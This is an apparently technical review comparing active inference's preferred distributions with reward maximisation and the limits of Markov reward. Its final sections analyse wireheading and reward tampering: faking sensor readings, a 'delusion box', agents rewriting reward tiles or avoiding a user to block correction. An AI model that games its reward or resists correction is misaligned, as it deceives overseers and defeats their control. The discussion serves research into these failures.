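Expected free energy adds an ambiguity term to the divergence, so an agent that minimises it only partly aims to match the preferred distribution. It favours spread in the states it visits but avoids noise in its sensors. The score therefore depends on how the designer models chance. In the last section's example, the preferred probability of food was 0.9, and the agent chose a sure meal over one that arrives nine times in ten because the model treated the luck as noise in the observation. The designer could instead model the same world with having food as a state, which chance determines and the agent then sees clearly. The ambiguity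 is then zero and the gamble matches the preference perfectly, so the agent takes it.

### Does the agent divide its time in proportion to its preferences?

Sajid and colleagues write that a reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, while an agent that matches a distribution spends time in states in proportion to how much it prefers their outcomes. By this account, an agent with P* = (0.8, 0.2) should spend a fifth of its time in the second room.

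Whether it does depends on how random the outcomes are and how they are scored, which the claim leaves out. Suppose the agent can walk into either room at each step and always arrives where it intended. No single action can then produce the 80/20 mix. Going to the first room has a divergence of 0.223 and going to the second has 1.609, so the agent chooses the first room at every step. Over five steps its total divergence is 1.12, compared with 2.50 for four visits to the first room and one to the second. With no randomness and a score for each step, the matcher therefore spends all its time in the first room, as the maximiser does.

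The agent does visit the rooms in the preferred proportions if it draws its actions at random from a softmax with a temperature of 1, because the weights are then exp(−0.223) = 0.8 and exp(−1.609) = 0.2. But this match depends on the number of doors into each room. If there are two doors into the first room and one into the second, the weights are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and the agent spends 89% of its time in the first room. A reinforcement learning agent that draws its actions from a softmax over the original rewards of 1.39 and 0 also divides its time 80/20, so the match is not specific to active inference.

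Randomness in the world has a different effect. Suppose a turntable behind a third door delivers the agent to the first room 80% of the time and to the second 20% of the time. The matcher always picks this door, because it produces the preferred proportions and so has zero divergence. The maximiser still goes directly to the first room. The clearest behavioural sign of a matcher is therefore that it may choose a gamble over the certainty of its favourite outcome.

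An agent can also produce the proportions in a world without chance if its objective scores all the visits in a run together. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (2019) trains a policy so that the distribution of states it visits over an episode of fixed length is close to a target. By this measure, four visits to the first room and one to the second are a perfect match. The value of a visit to the second room depends on how often the agent has already been there, so the score is not a sum of separate scores for each step. According to the paper, the policy would head for the target's most likely state without the entropy term. This is a reinforcement learning method, and Sajid and colleagues themselves cite it as one that matches distributions. So either framework can adopt an objective that makes an agent divide its time in proportion to preference.

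Millidge and colleagues make a related claim about what psychologists call probability matching in people. When one option pays 90% of the time and another pays 10% of the time, people often choose the worse option on about a tenth of trials, though they would earn more by never choosing it. According to the paper, minimising a divergence produces this behaviour, so it may not be simple irrationality.

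Minimising divergence from a preferred distribution predicts probability matching only for particular preferences. Suppose one option pays on 90% of trials and the other on 10%. Someone who matches these probabilities chooses the better option 90% of the time and gets paid on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of trials. The theory predicts this behaviour if their preferred probability of being paid is exactly 0.82. If they prefer to be paid 90% of the time or more, their best policy is always to choose the better option. The theory also predicts matching if the preferred distribution is over the options themselves and already has the 90/10 split. Minimising a divergence doesn't imply either preference.

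### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the journal *Neural Computation* in 2023, worked out conditions under which active inference chooses the same actions as reward maximisation. They consider problems with finitely many states and actions, a fixed number of steps and no discounting. The agent knows the reward function and the probabilities with which each action leads to each state. Its preferred distribution over states is proportional to exp(λR), and they let λ grow without limit. (They write β for this λ.)

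Their standard of success is Bellman optimality. A policy is Bellman optimal if, from every state and at every step, no other policy has a higher expected total reward. Backward induction finds such a policy by working out the best last action for every state the agent might be in, then the best second-to-last action given what the agent will do afterwards, and so on back to the present.

They first consider an agent that can see its state and compares fixed sequences of actions. As λ grows, the entropy term in the matcher's objective above shrinks, so the sequence with the lowest expected free energy is also one with the highest expected reward. If several sequences earn the same reward, the entropy term breaks the tie, and the agent picks the one that leaves its future states most varied.

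When the agent has only a few plans to choose from, a finite λ is enough. The agent that can walk into the first room or use the turntable always earns 1.39 by walking in and earns 1.11 on average with the turntable, a gap of 0.28. The turntable's entropy is 0.50, so the matcher switches to walking in once 0.50/λ is less than 0.28, at a λ of about 1.8. For example, it uses the turntable at λ = 1 but walks in at λ = 3.

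The theorems concern the action the agent prefers at each finite λ as λ grows. In practice, a designer who wants a reward maximiser should therefore use a large but finite λ rather than the limiting distribution itself. The limiting distribution gives zero probability to every state except the best ones, so any plan with any chance of missing them has an infinite divergence, and the agent could not distinguish a plan that might narrowly miss them from one that might end in disaster.

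Even in the limit, the standard form of active inference is Bellman optimal only when the agent plans one step ahead. For each possible first action, the agent adds up the softmax weights of all the action sequences that start with it, then takes the action with the largest total. Since the later actions in each sequence are fixed in advance, the agent undervalues actions that would let it respond to what happens next, as in the Reactivity Maze.

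The remedy is a version of active inference called sophisticated inference. It scores an action by its immediate divergence plus the score the agent expects if it also acts well afterwards:

G(a|s) = KL(P(s′|s,a)‖P*(s′)) + E[min G(a′|s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and the minimum is over the next action a′. In the maze, the agent would work out its best move from each place it might land before deciding whether to visit the cue. Da Costa and colleagues prove that as λ grows, this scheme coincides with backward induction for any finite number of steps, and so is Bellman optimal. Ties again go to the action that leaves future states most varied.

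The results extend to agents that can't see the hidden state, provided that their beliefs follow Bayes' rule exactly. Among tied plans, these agents favour those that lead to varied states and to observations that reveal those states clearly. But Da Costa and colleagues note that the published version of sophisticated inference generally uses approximate beliefs to save computation, so how well it maximises reward depends on how good the approximation is. They still infer that it will vastly outperform the standard scheme on most tasks where the aim is to collect reward.

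The theorems support the sceptic more than they might seem to. They show that active inference can do what reward maximisation does on these problems, but only if the designer starts with a reward function and makes λ large. In the limit of large λ, the preferred distribution adds only a rule for breaking ties to the reward.

### Expected free energy as a reward

The theorems do not settle what the agent is doing at an ordinary value of λ, where it may forgo reward for variety or information. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) shows that the agent can still count as maximising a different reward.

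The simplest case is an agent that can see its state and plans as in sophisticated inference. Its score for a single step is KL(P(s′|s,a)‖P*(s′)), which depends only on the present state and the action. An ordinary reward function may depend on exactly those two things. So anyone can define a reward

r(s,a) = −KL(P(s′|s,a)‖P*(s′))

and give it to a standard reinforcement learning agent, which will then choose as the matcher does. In the two-room example, the rewards are −0.223 for walking into the first room, −1.609 for the second and 0 for the turntable. The agent takes the turntable.

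This repairs the equivalence argument for such agents, but the reward is no longer ln P*, because it also depends on the probabilities with which actions lead to states. If the turntable wears out and delivers the agent to the first room only half the time, its reward under this formula falls from 0 to −0.223, although the preferred distribution has not changed. The rewards of an agent still learning how the world works would change as it learned.

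When the agent can't see its state, Wei uses a standard device from reinforcement learning. A POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose "states" are the agent's beliefs. In the usual version, the reward for an action is the average of R over the states the agent thinks it might be in, and each new observation moves the agent to a new belief by Bayes' rule. Wei constructs another decision process of this type for expected free energy. Its reward for taking action a with belief b is

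r(b,a) = E[ln P*(o′)] + IG(b,a)

where o′ is the next observation and IG is the information gain. For the grid robot that has read green once and stays on its tile, the expected log preference is −0.76 and the information gain is 0.29, so the reward is −0.48. This is the robot's expected free energy for one step with the sign reversed.

The other difference is in how beliefs change during planning. In standard active inference, the agent predicts where it will be but not what it will have learned by then. This is called open-loop planning. If the robot plans to read the floor twice, its planned belief before the second reading is still 0.75, so it expects that reading to add another 0.29 of information. The second reading would actually add only about 0.13 on average, because some of its information repeats the first. Sophisticated inference avoids this double counting by updating its planned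 beliefs with the observations it might make, as an ordinary POMDP planner does. The remaining difference from reward maximisation is then the information gain, which has a weight of 1/λ relative to R.

Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, had reached a similar result by treating expected free energy as the negative of a value function. Expected free energy obeys a recursion very like Bellman's equation, and the reward at each step is again a log preference plus a term for information, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can work with it. Wei then uses the belief construction to bound how much less reward an active inference agent gets than the best possible agent.

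A reward on beliefs can't in general be derived from an ordinary reward on states and actions. If the robot is certain that its tile is the goal, or certain that it isn't, a floor reading teaches it nothing, so it gains zero. A reward on states and actions would have to give an uncertain robot the average of these two cases, which is also zero. But a robot that believes its tile is the goal with probability 0.75 expects to gain 0.29 from the reading.

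Reinforcement learning researchers have extended the POMDP to include rewards on beliefs. As Wei notes, they use such rewards for tasks like exploring an area, where the whole aim is to reduce uncertainty. An agent can also calculate expected free energy from its own observations and model, which fits the sense of "receiving" a reward in which the goal is the agent's own. Whether expected free energy is a reward therefore depends on the definition. If rewards must be functions of states and actions, it is something new, but if they can also depend on beliefs, it is a particular reward function with a built-in bonus for information.

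### Who owns the reward, and who has to write it?

Sajid and colleagues draw the distinction differently, arguing that in active inference the reward attached to an outcome is a feature of the creature that observes it, not of the environment. Two creatures may prefer different things in the same place, and a creature's preferences may change over time. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) agree in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, saying that in reinforcement learning each environment has to supply its own reward signal, whereas an active inference agent would pursue its preferences in any environment.

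An MDP includes a reward function but doesn't specify whether that function sits inside the agent or outside it. Reinforcement learning software usually puts it outside, in a simulated environment that sends back a reward after each action, but the theory doesn't require this. An engineer can put two robots with different reward functions in the same building, or move one robot and its reward function to another building. The move works if the reward depends on something the robot can observe in both places, and a preferred distribution over observations has the same requirement.

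To illustrate how difficult it is to write rewards, Sajid and colleagues ask whether an agent that controls a thermostat should get a positive reward for turning on the heating only in winter. A preferred distribution over room temperature would avoid the question, but so would a reward for being near the right temperature. The question arises because the original reward is for an action, while the designer cares about the result.

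Torresan and colleagues take the opposite view, writing that specifying a preferred distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function" and that the two frameworks have more in common than people often claim. Their best evidence is that large-scale active inference agents commonly receive the environment's own reward as one of their observations, with a preferred distribution that favours high values of it. Somebody has still written a reward function for those systems, and the preference only makes the agent pursue that reward. Shin and colleagues likewise say that setting the preferences is the same problem as designing the rewards.

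Torresan and colleagues are right that in either framework someone has to decide which outcomes are better and by how much, unless the agent learns this in some other way. But their statement doesn't give a designer enough to turn a reward function into a preferred distribution. The designer also has to choose λ, and at λ = 1 the agent with the turntable will end up in the wrong room one time in five.

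## Which goals a reward can express and which a distribution can

Any reward function can be converted into a preferred distribution, so a distribution can express every goal that a reward can, as long as the agent maximises its expected log preference. To show that distributions are more flexible, their proponents need a goal that only a distribution can express. Several theorems about the limits of reward help them find one.

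### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues state their conditions on preferences over histories as five axioms. Because the world may be random, the preferences also cover gambles, such as an even chance of two histories. A Markov reward is one that depends only on the agent's latest experience. Some Markov reward reproduces the preferences if and only if they satisfy all five axioms.

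Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two gambles or be indifferent between them. Critics who think some values can't be compared would drop this requirement. Transitivity requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Few critics would drop this for a goal that someone designs. Psychologists have found that people's choices often violate such rules, but Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from pursuing it well.

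Independence requires that if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C. A limit on averages violates this. Suppose a robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while using at most 10 units of battery on average. Route A uses 10 units and delivers one parcel. Route B delivers three but uses 12 units, which breaks the limit, so A is better. Route C uses 8 units and delivers nothing. A coin toss between B and C meets the limit, using 10 units and delivering 1.5 parcels on average, while a toss between A and C delivers only 0.5. Mixing both routes with C reverses the preference, so anyone who wants such limits would drop independence.

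Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Someone who regards C as infinitely bad would reject continuity.

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, concerns time. Putting the same experience in front of two futures must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that experience. With γ = 1, for example, an agent that faces two equally likely futures must not care which of them the extra experience precedes. If all five axioms hold, the value of a history is

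u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t is the first observation and action and h is the rest.

Critics who care about risk would drop this axiom. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a cautious agent that prefers a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble's average reward is higher. An agent has this preference if it values a run at the square root of its total reward, which gives 2.24 for the sure reward and 1.66 for the gamble. But if it has already received 100, the values are 10.25 and 10.27, so it takes the gamble. The reward it has already received reverses its preference, which the fifth axiom forbids. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all possible trajectories in the same order must have returns that differ only by a scale factor and a constant,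 so no Markov reward can have returns equal to the square root of another's.

The designer can fix this failure by including the total so far in the state and setting the reward at each step to the increase in the total's square root. More generally, the first four axioms guarantee that a scalar reward exists, though it may depend on the whole history. With the fifth axiom, the reward needs to depend only on the latest experience.

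Other attitudes to risk also violate independence. An agent that scores gambles by their mean minus three times their variance prefers a sure 1 to a sure 0, but prefers a sure 0 to an even chance of 1 or 0, which scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem in a similar example to the fifth axiom and say that a richer state solves it. A richer state can make the right policy optimal in their example, but no scalar reward reproduces the agent's whole ranking of gambles.

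Later work largely accepts the theorem. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats the reward hypothesis as settled given the theorem's axioms, and uses those axioms to argue that open-ended evolution is a different kind of goal-directed behaviour. Researchers now disagree about which axioms a goal should satisfy.

### A two-state task that no Markov reward captures

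In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues asked which tasks a designer can convey with a Markov reward when the environment is fixed and finite. They considered three kinds of task:

- a set of acceptable policies, all of which must score higher than every other policy
- a partial ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a partial ordering of trajectories, such as "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least reach the halfway point in under twenty"

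"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" (Abel et al., 2021) defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories. For each kind of task, it proves that some environment contains a task no Markov reward captures. The paper considers only deterministic policies, which assign one action to each state.

Their simplest interesting case has two states. To make it concrete, suppose an agent alternates between a left room and a right room whatever it does, and each room has a red button and a blue one. The task is to press red in one room and blue in the other, either way round. Let L(red) be the total discounted reward from always pressing red in the left room, and so on. The four policies then have these values:

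| Policy | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Red left, blue right | Yes | L(red) + R(blue) |
| Blue left, red right | Yes | L(blue) + R(red) |
| Red in both | No | L(red) + R(red) |
| Blue in both | No | L(blue) + R(blue) |

The two acceptable values have the same sum as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. In Bowling and colleagues' terms, the task violates temporal γ-indifference, because whether red or blue is better now depends on the last button pressed. Adding that button to the state solves the problem, since the designer can then give a reward of 1 for each change of colour.

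Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of these sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their algorithms efficiently determine whether a suitable reward exists and construct it if it does, but the designer has to know the environment. Even if a task can be expressed in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both.

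Markov rewards are limited in which rankings and sets of policies they can express. Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal, but this helps little if the designer doesn't already know the best policy. They also point out that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly too.

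Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward as one of many languages for goals and take its meaning to be preferences over policies. They list a dozen or so other languages, including logical formulas and limits on risk, and leave open what axioms goals should satisfy. They also restate the 2021 theorem too strongly, as if every finite environment contained a task that no reward can express. An environment with a single state is a counterexample, because a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest captures any set of acceptable policies.

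### Several rewards in place of one

In 2021 Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, and that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that agents need a separate reward for each objective. They objected that a weighted sum rules out some reasonable compromises.

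Suppose a robot delivers parcels to two households. Plan A delivers ten to the first and none to the second, plan B does the reverse, and plan C delivers four to each. If the households' parcels are weighted by w and 1 − w, the plans score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. For any w, at least one of A and B scores 5 or more, so no weights select C. Yet a designer who cares most about the worse-off household would choose C.

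This example depends on whether the designer wants fairness in each run or on average. A coin toss between A and B delivers five parcels to each household on average, which beats C, but one household gets nothing in every run. If the designer wants fairness in each run, a single reward is enough, because the robot can count its deliveries to each household and receive the smaller count as its reward at the end. If the designer wants fairness on average, the coin toss is best, but a weighted sum can at most rank it equal to A and B.

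Skalse and Abate consider rankings of policies based on the expected returns of several rewards. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if a weighted sum of those rewards does, which means trading them off at fixed rates. Outside degenerate cases, this excludes ranking policies by their worst expected return, counting how many targets they meet, giving one reward strict priority, or maximising one reward subject to a minimum on another.

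Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology, noting that pain demands an immediate response while hunger can wait, and that the value of food changes with how hungry an animal is. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a Markov reward can depend on hunger and be higher for food when the animal needs it. Their practical argument is better. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, and people can see what trade-off it made and correct it. A designer can keep these benefits even if the agent combines the separate rewards into a weighted sum when it acts.

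Keeping the rewards separate doesn't help if the objectives are impossible to compare. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of values such as happiness and justice. Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both, and incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Improving one option slightly can distinguish incomparability from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two careers should take the first if it comes with an extra pound a year, but someone who finds them incomparable may remain just as undecided.

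Completeness rules out incomparable values, and a reward function puts everything on one numerical scale. Abel and colleagues ask designers to be aware of what they give up by using reward and to be open to other ways of expressing goals, but they do not conclude that designers should abandon it.

### Half the time in each of two rooms

A preferred distribution can express some goals that a Markov reward can't. For example, suppose an agent can stay where it is or move between two rooms at each step, and its goal is to spend half its time in each. If one room has a higher reward, the agent should stay there. If the rewards are equal, staying in one room earns as much as dividing its time.

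A preferred distribution of one half for each room can single out an even split of time between the rooms, but only if the agent compares it with the right prediction. The table scores four plans. The "at each step" score compares the preference with the probability of being in each room at each step, as predicted from the start of the run. The "expected visits" score uses the average share of time in each room over all possible runs, and the "within a run" score uses the actual shares in each individual long run.

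| Plan | Reward per step, if both rooms pay 1 | Divergence at each step | Divergence of expected visits | Average divergence within a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in one room | 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Alternate | 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 1 | 0 | 0 | Near 0 |
| Toss a coin once, then stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

If the goal is for an agent to split its time equally between two rooms, the usual score, which compares predicted and preferred distributions at each step, fails to capture it. This score rates perfect alternation as badly as never moving, because in both cases the agent always knows which room it will be in. It also gives a perfect rating to choosing a room by a single coin toss and staying there forever. Capturing the goal requires a divergence over long-run visits, computed separately for each run, because an average across runs would still rate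 the single coin toss as perfect.

A Markov reward for changing rooms would make the agent alternate between them and so meet the goal of splitting its time evenly. But it would give a far lower score to a plan that spends ten steps in each room at a time, which splits the time just as evenly, so the reward expresses only one way of reaching that goal.

The same kind of divergence captures the task with the red and blue buttons. If the preferred distribution is half red and half blue over all the buttons the agent presses, both acceptable policies have a divergence of zero, and pressing the same colour everywhere has a divergence of 0.693. So a distribution can express a task that no Markov reward on the same states can.

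The divergence succeeds because it violates independence. In the two-room case, the agent is indifferent between a run in the first room and a run in the second, so independence would make it indifferent between either run and a coin toss to choose one. An agent that scores expected visits strictly prefers the toss, but if it plans afresh after the coin has landed, it would prefer to toss again. Scoring the visits within each run avoids this problem, but that score depends on history, and a scalar reward with enough memory could reproduce it.

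### Solving it with a changing reward

Reinforcement learning researchers call the study of such objectives convex reinforcement learning. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which is the share of time it spends taking each action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) presents ordinary reinforcement learning as the special case in which the objective is linear in these shares, since expected reward is the sum of each share times its reward. In convex reinforcement learning, the agent minimises a convex function of the shares, such as their divergence from a target.

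*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves that some convex objectives cannot be expressed by any fixed reward. Any fixed reward has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but some convex objectives require the agent to randomise. The paper then shows that a changing reward solves the problem, using a game in which the agent maximises the current reward and an opponent resets it after each round.

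In the two-room case, one version of the opponent sets the reward for each room, up to a constant, to

r(room) = ln(preferred share / average share so far)

If the agent has spent 80% of its time in the first room so far, the reward is ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.47 for the first room and ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 for the second. The agent therefore goes to the second room, which raises its average share of time there and lowers the reward for being there. Any standard algorithm can train the agent in each round. Under certain conditions, the gap between the average result and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds. One condition is that rewards stay bounded. This formula gives an infinite reward for a room the agent has never visited, so the designer would have to adjust it for that case.

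The guarantee covers the average of the policies, not each one. Half of them might stay in the first room and half in the second, so an agent that draws one policy for each run spends the whole run in one room. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats this as a general problem. Real agents run only a limited number of times, and a policy that is best for expected visits can do much worse over a few runs than another policy would.

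The reply from convex reinforcement learning is right that algorithms built for reward can pursue a preferred distribution over visits. But the designer still specifies the goal as a distribution, and the algorithm computes temporary rewards from it. The Markov form of the reward hypothesis still fails for these goals.

Greater expressive power also makes optimisation harder. *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* notes that methods based on a state's value lose their meaning when the objective isn't linear, because the worth of each visit to a state then depends on all the other visits. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying objectives, including arbitrary functions of occupancy measures. They argue that none is both the most expressive and straightforward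 to optimise with current techniques. The gap is narrowing for some classes of objective. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) analyses one such class in environments with a particular mathematical structure.

### What a distribution does not add

A divergence gives every policy a number, so it ranks every pair of policies just as a reward does. A designer who can't compare happiness with justice still has to choose a probability for each. To avoid comparing them, the designer could keep several preferred distributions and call one policy better than another only if it is better under all of them, but could do the same with several reward functions.

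A preferred distribution that is the same at every step also cannot express the order of observations. Suppose a hospital robot should clean its gripper before touching a patient. "Clean, then touch" and "touch, then clean" contain the same two observations, so the distribution gives them the same score. A distribution over whole sequences can score them differently, but with ten possible observations there are ten billion sequences of ten steps. It is usually easier to record the last cleaning in the state, which works equally well for a reward.

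Neither framework easily expresses a requirement about what the agent could do. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that should always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it does. In a known environment, a designer can list the states from which return is possible and reward the agent for staying among them. But Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from trivial cases, no single ordinary reward expresses such a task in every environment. A fixed preferred distribution over states has a similar weakness, because it also scores where the agent goes and ignores where else it could have gone.

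Absolute bans are hard to express with either a reward or a preferred distribution. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a plan worse than every safe plan. This preference violates continuity, and no finite penalty can express it, because a large enough gain would always justify some risk. They prove that it requires a reward with two components. The agent first compares plans by their probability of avoiding the outcome and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. As they acknowledge, this is appropriate only when the objectives can't be traded off. An agent strictly following this rule would give up any amount of useful work for a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk.

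If the banned outcome has a preferred probability of zero, every plan that risks it has the same infinite divergence, so the divergence can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 90% risk. The two-component reward still ranks the 1% risk as better.

A tiny preferred probability deters an agent much less than it appears to. Suppose a delivery robot's preferred distribution gives a delivery 0.9, no delivery 0.1 and a crash one in a million (with the other two adjusted very slightly so that the total is 1). The robot can stay at home or attempt a delivery that ends in success or a crash. If it maximises expected log preference, it will accept a crash risk of up to 16%, because the logarithm turns one in a million into a penalty of only 13.8. If it minimises the divergence, it will accept almost 20%. The designer could limit the first robot to a crash risk of one in a million only by using a preferred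 probability with about 950,000 zeros after the decimal point. A reward function could set the same limit with a penalty of about 2.2 million.

Even indifference is harder to specify with a distribution, because it depends on how the designer describes the outcomes. Equal rewards for two rooms become a preferred probability of one half for each. Suppose the second room has a lamp that is on half the time, and the designer lists "second room, lamp on" and "second room, lamp off" as separate observations. Equal rewards then become a preferred probability of one third for each of the three observations, and an agent that matches its long-run visits to this distribution will spend two-thirds of its time in the second room. A reward maximiser would remain indifferent. The designer can correct these probabilities by hand, but when a camera can produce millions of images, it is much harder to know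 which should count as the same outcome.

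## What the preference should be about: sensor readings, states of the world or the reward signal

A designer has to decide what the outcomes are before dividing probability among them. Suppose an agent can switch on a heater to keep a room warm. A thermometer reads "warm" or "cold", and a computer turns each reading into a score, 1 for warm and 0 for cold, and shows it on a display. The designer cares about the room, but could define the agent's preference over the thermometer's readings, the states of the room or the scores.

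### What each choice asks of the designer

To write a preference about the reading, such as P*(reads warm) = 0.99, the designer only has to know which readings go with a warm room. Champion and colleagues point out that this is often the practical choice, because the designer can't specify preferred states without a full generative model, which an agent that is still learning may not have.

A designer can specify a preference about the room only if the agent's model represents the room's temperature and the designer can find that representation. This is easy in a model the designer wrote by hand, but a neural network learns its own states, which may combine temperature with daylight or the number of people present.

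If the preference is about the reward signal, the designer doesn't need to know anything about the agent's model. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) lists what the designer must specify for several kinds of agent and leaves the entry for reinforcement learning blank. The blank slightly understates what is required, since somebody still has to build the computer that produces the reward.

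| Preference about | What the designer must know | What can satisfy it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reading | Which readings go with a warm room | A warm room or a warm thermometer | The thermometer stops tracking the room |
| The room | Which part of the agent's model stands for the room's temperature | A room that the agent's model counts as warm | The model is wrong, or its states are hard to interpret |
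| The score | How to produce a score that tracks warmth | A warm room, a warm thermometer or an altered display | The score stops tracking the room |

The heater affects the room, the room affects the thermometer, and the thermometer affects the score. A designer who sets the preference on a later step in this chain needs to know less about the agent's model, but gives the agent more ways to satisfy the preference while the room stays cold.

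### A lamp beside the thermometer

Suppose the thermometer is accurate and the heater warms the room 90% of the time. The agent can instead switch on a lamp beside the thermometer, which always makes the thermometer read warm but leaves the room cold. The agent knows all of this. The table gives its expected free energy (lower is better) when the preferred probability of either a warm reading or a warm room is 0.99.

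| | Expected free energy, preference about the reading | Expected free energy, preference about the room | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.9 |
| Lamp | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1 |

An agent that prefers a warm reading uses the lamp, and so does one that maximises the score. Neither has made a mistake, because both know that the room is cold but have no preference about the room itself. The heater offers more information, since the reading reveals whether it worked. The table already includes this information, but it isn't enough to favour the heater.

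If the designer lowers the preferred probability of a warm reading to 0.9, the agent chooses the heater, because the heater's mix of readings now matches the preferred one exactly. But a lamp that comes on at random nine times in ten would score just as well. An agent with enough control over its sensor can produce any distribution of readings the designer specifies.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this temptation in a general form. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. The box at first passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace its observations with any others. They then asked which of four idealised agents, all excellent at learning and planning, would use the box. They gave arguments for their answers, but not full proofs.

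The reinforcement learning agent programs the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose the agent would earn an average reward of r̄ without using the box, and assigns probability P to the box existing. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), which assumes the agent would earn the maximum if there were no box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. For an agent that would earn 0.9 without using the box, this threshold is about 91%.

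The goal-seeking agent is closer to one with preferred observations, because its goal depends only on what it observes. It can reach the goal only once, and each step of delay halves the value. If a box could fake the right observations in one step and earning them takes four, the agent uses the box when it thinks the chance that the box exists is greater than one in eight.

The prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation correctly, so it programs the box to output something simple. The knowledge-seeking agent seeks observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible. It is the only agent that does not keep using the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from invented observations.

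The reinforcement learning agent has to replace only its reward and can leave its other observations alone, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations that tell them about the world. A preference about sensor readings may therefore leave an agent less capable after tampering than a reward would. Ring and Orseau also consider worlds that can rewrite the agent's own code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because once it controls its reward it only has to stay intact.

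Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres and neglected to eat. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats it as a form of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the measurement. In other forms, the agent leaves the measurement alone. For example, if the computer reads an accurate thermometer once an hour, an agent can earn a full score by heating the room only for the last few minutes of each hour.

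An agent that has never tampered with anything may not know whether tampering would increase its reward. Its experience fits both the theory that reward depends on the room and the theory that reward is the number on the display. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) argues that an ordinary Bayesian agent would gain by tampering to find out which theory is true, since it could change its strategy afterwards. The paper proposes instead an agent that judges each plan by how well it would do under the least favourable theory the agent takes seriously. This agent leaves the display alone, because tampering yields little reward under the first theory.

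### Altering the score and altering its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An agent can tamper with the reward function, for instance by reprogramming the computer to show 1 for every reading, or with the function's inputs, as the lamp does. In the paper's terms, an agent has an instrumental goal to do something if it can do it and doing so would raise the reward it observes.

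They illustrate the first kind with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward function rewards rocks until the agent visits the user, which corrects it. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard reinforcement learning agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

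The first remedy is to have the agent judge all future states by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from having a more generous one later. But if it foresees that a corrected function would change how it acts later, it has a reason to prevent the correction, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it instead plans as though it would control all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds. Among other conditions, this result requires that nobody else reacts to the reward function. Otherwise, an agent might rewrite its function to convince others that it will cooperate.

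An active inference agent already resembles this last agent. It scores all future observations with its present P*, and in the usual form it compares whole policies as if it would carry them out itself. It therefore gains nothing by rewriting P* or by stopping its designer from rewriting it. A reward maximiser that computes its own reward can also have this property. An active inference agent that receives its reward from outside as an observation, as many do in experiments, can still gain by altering the source of that reward.

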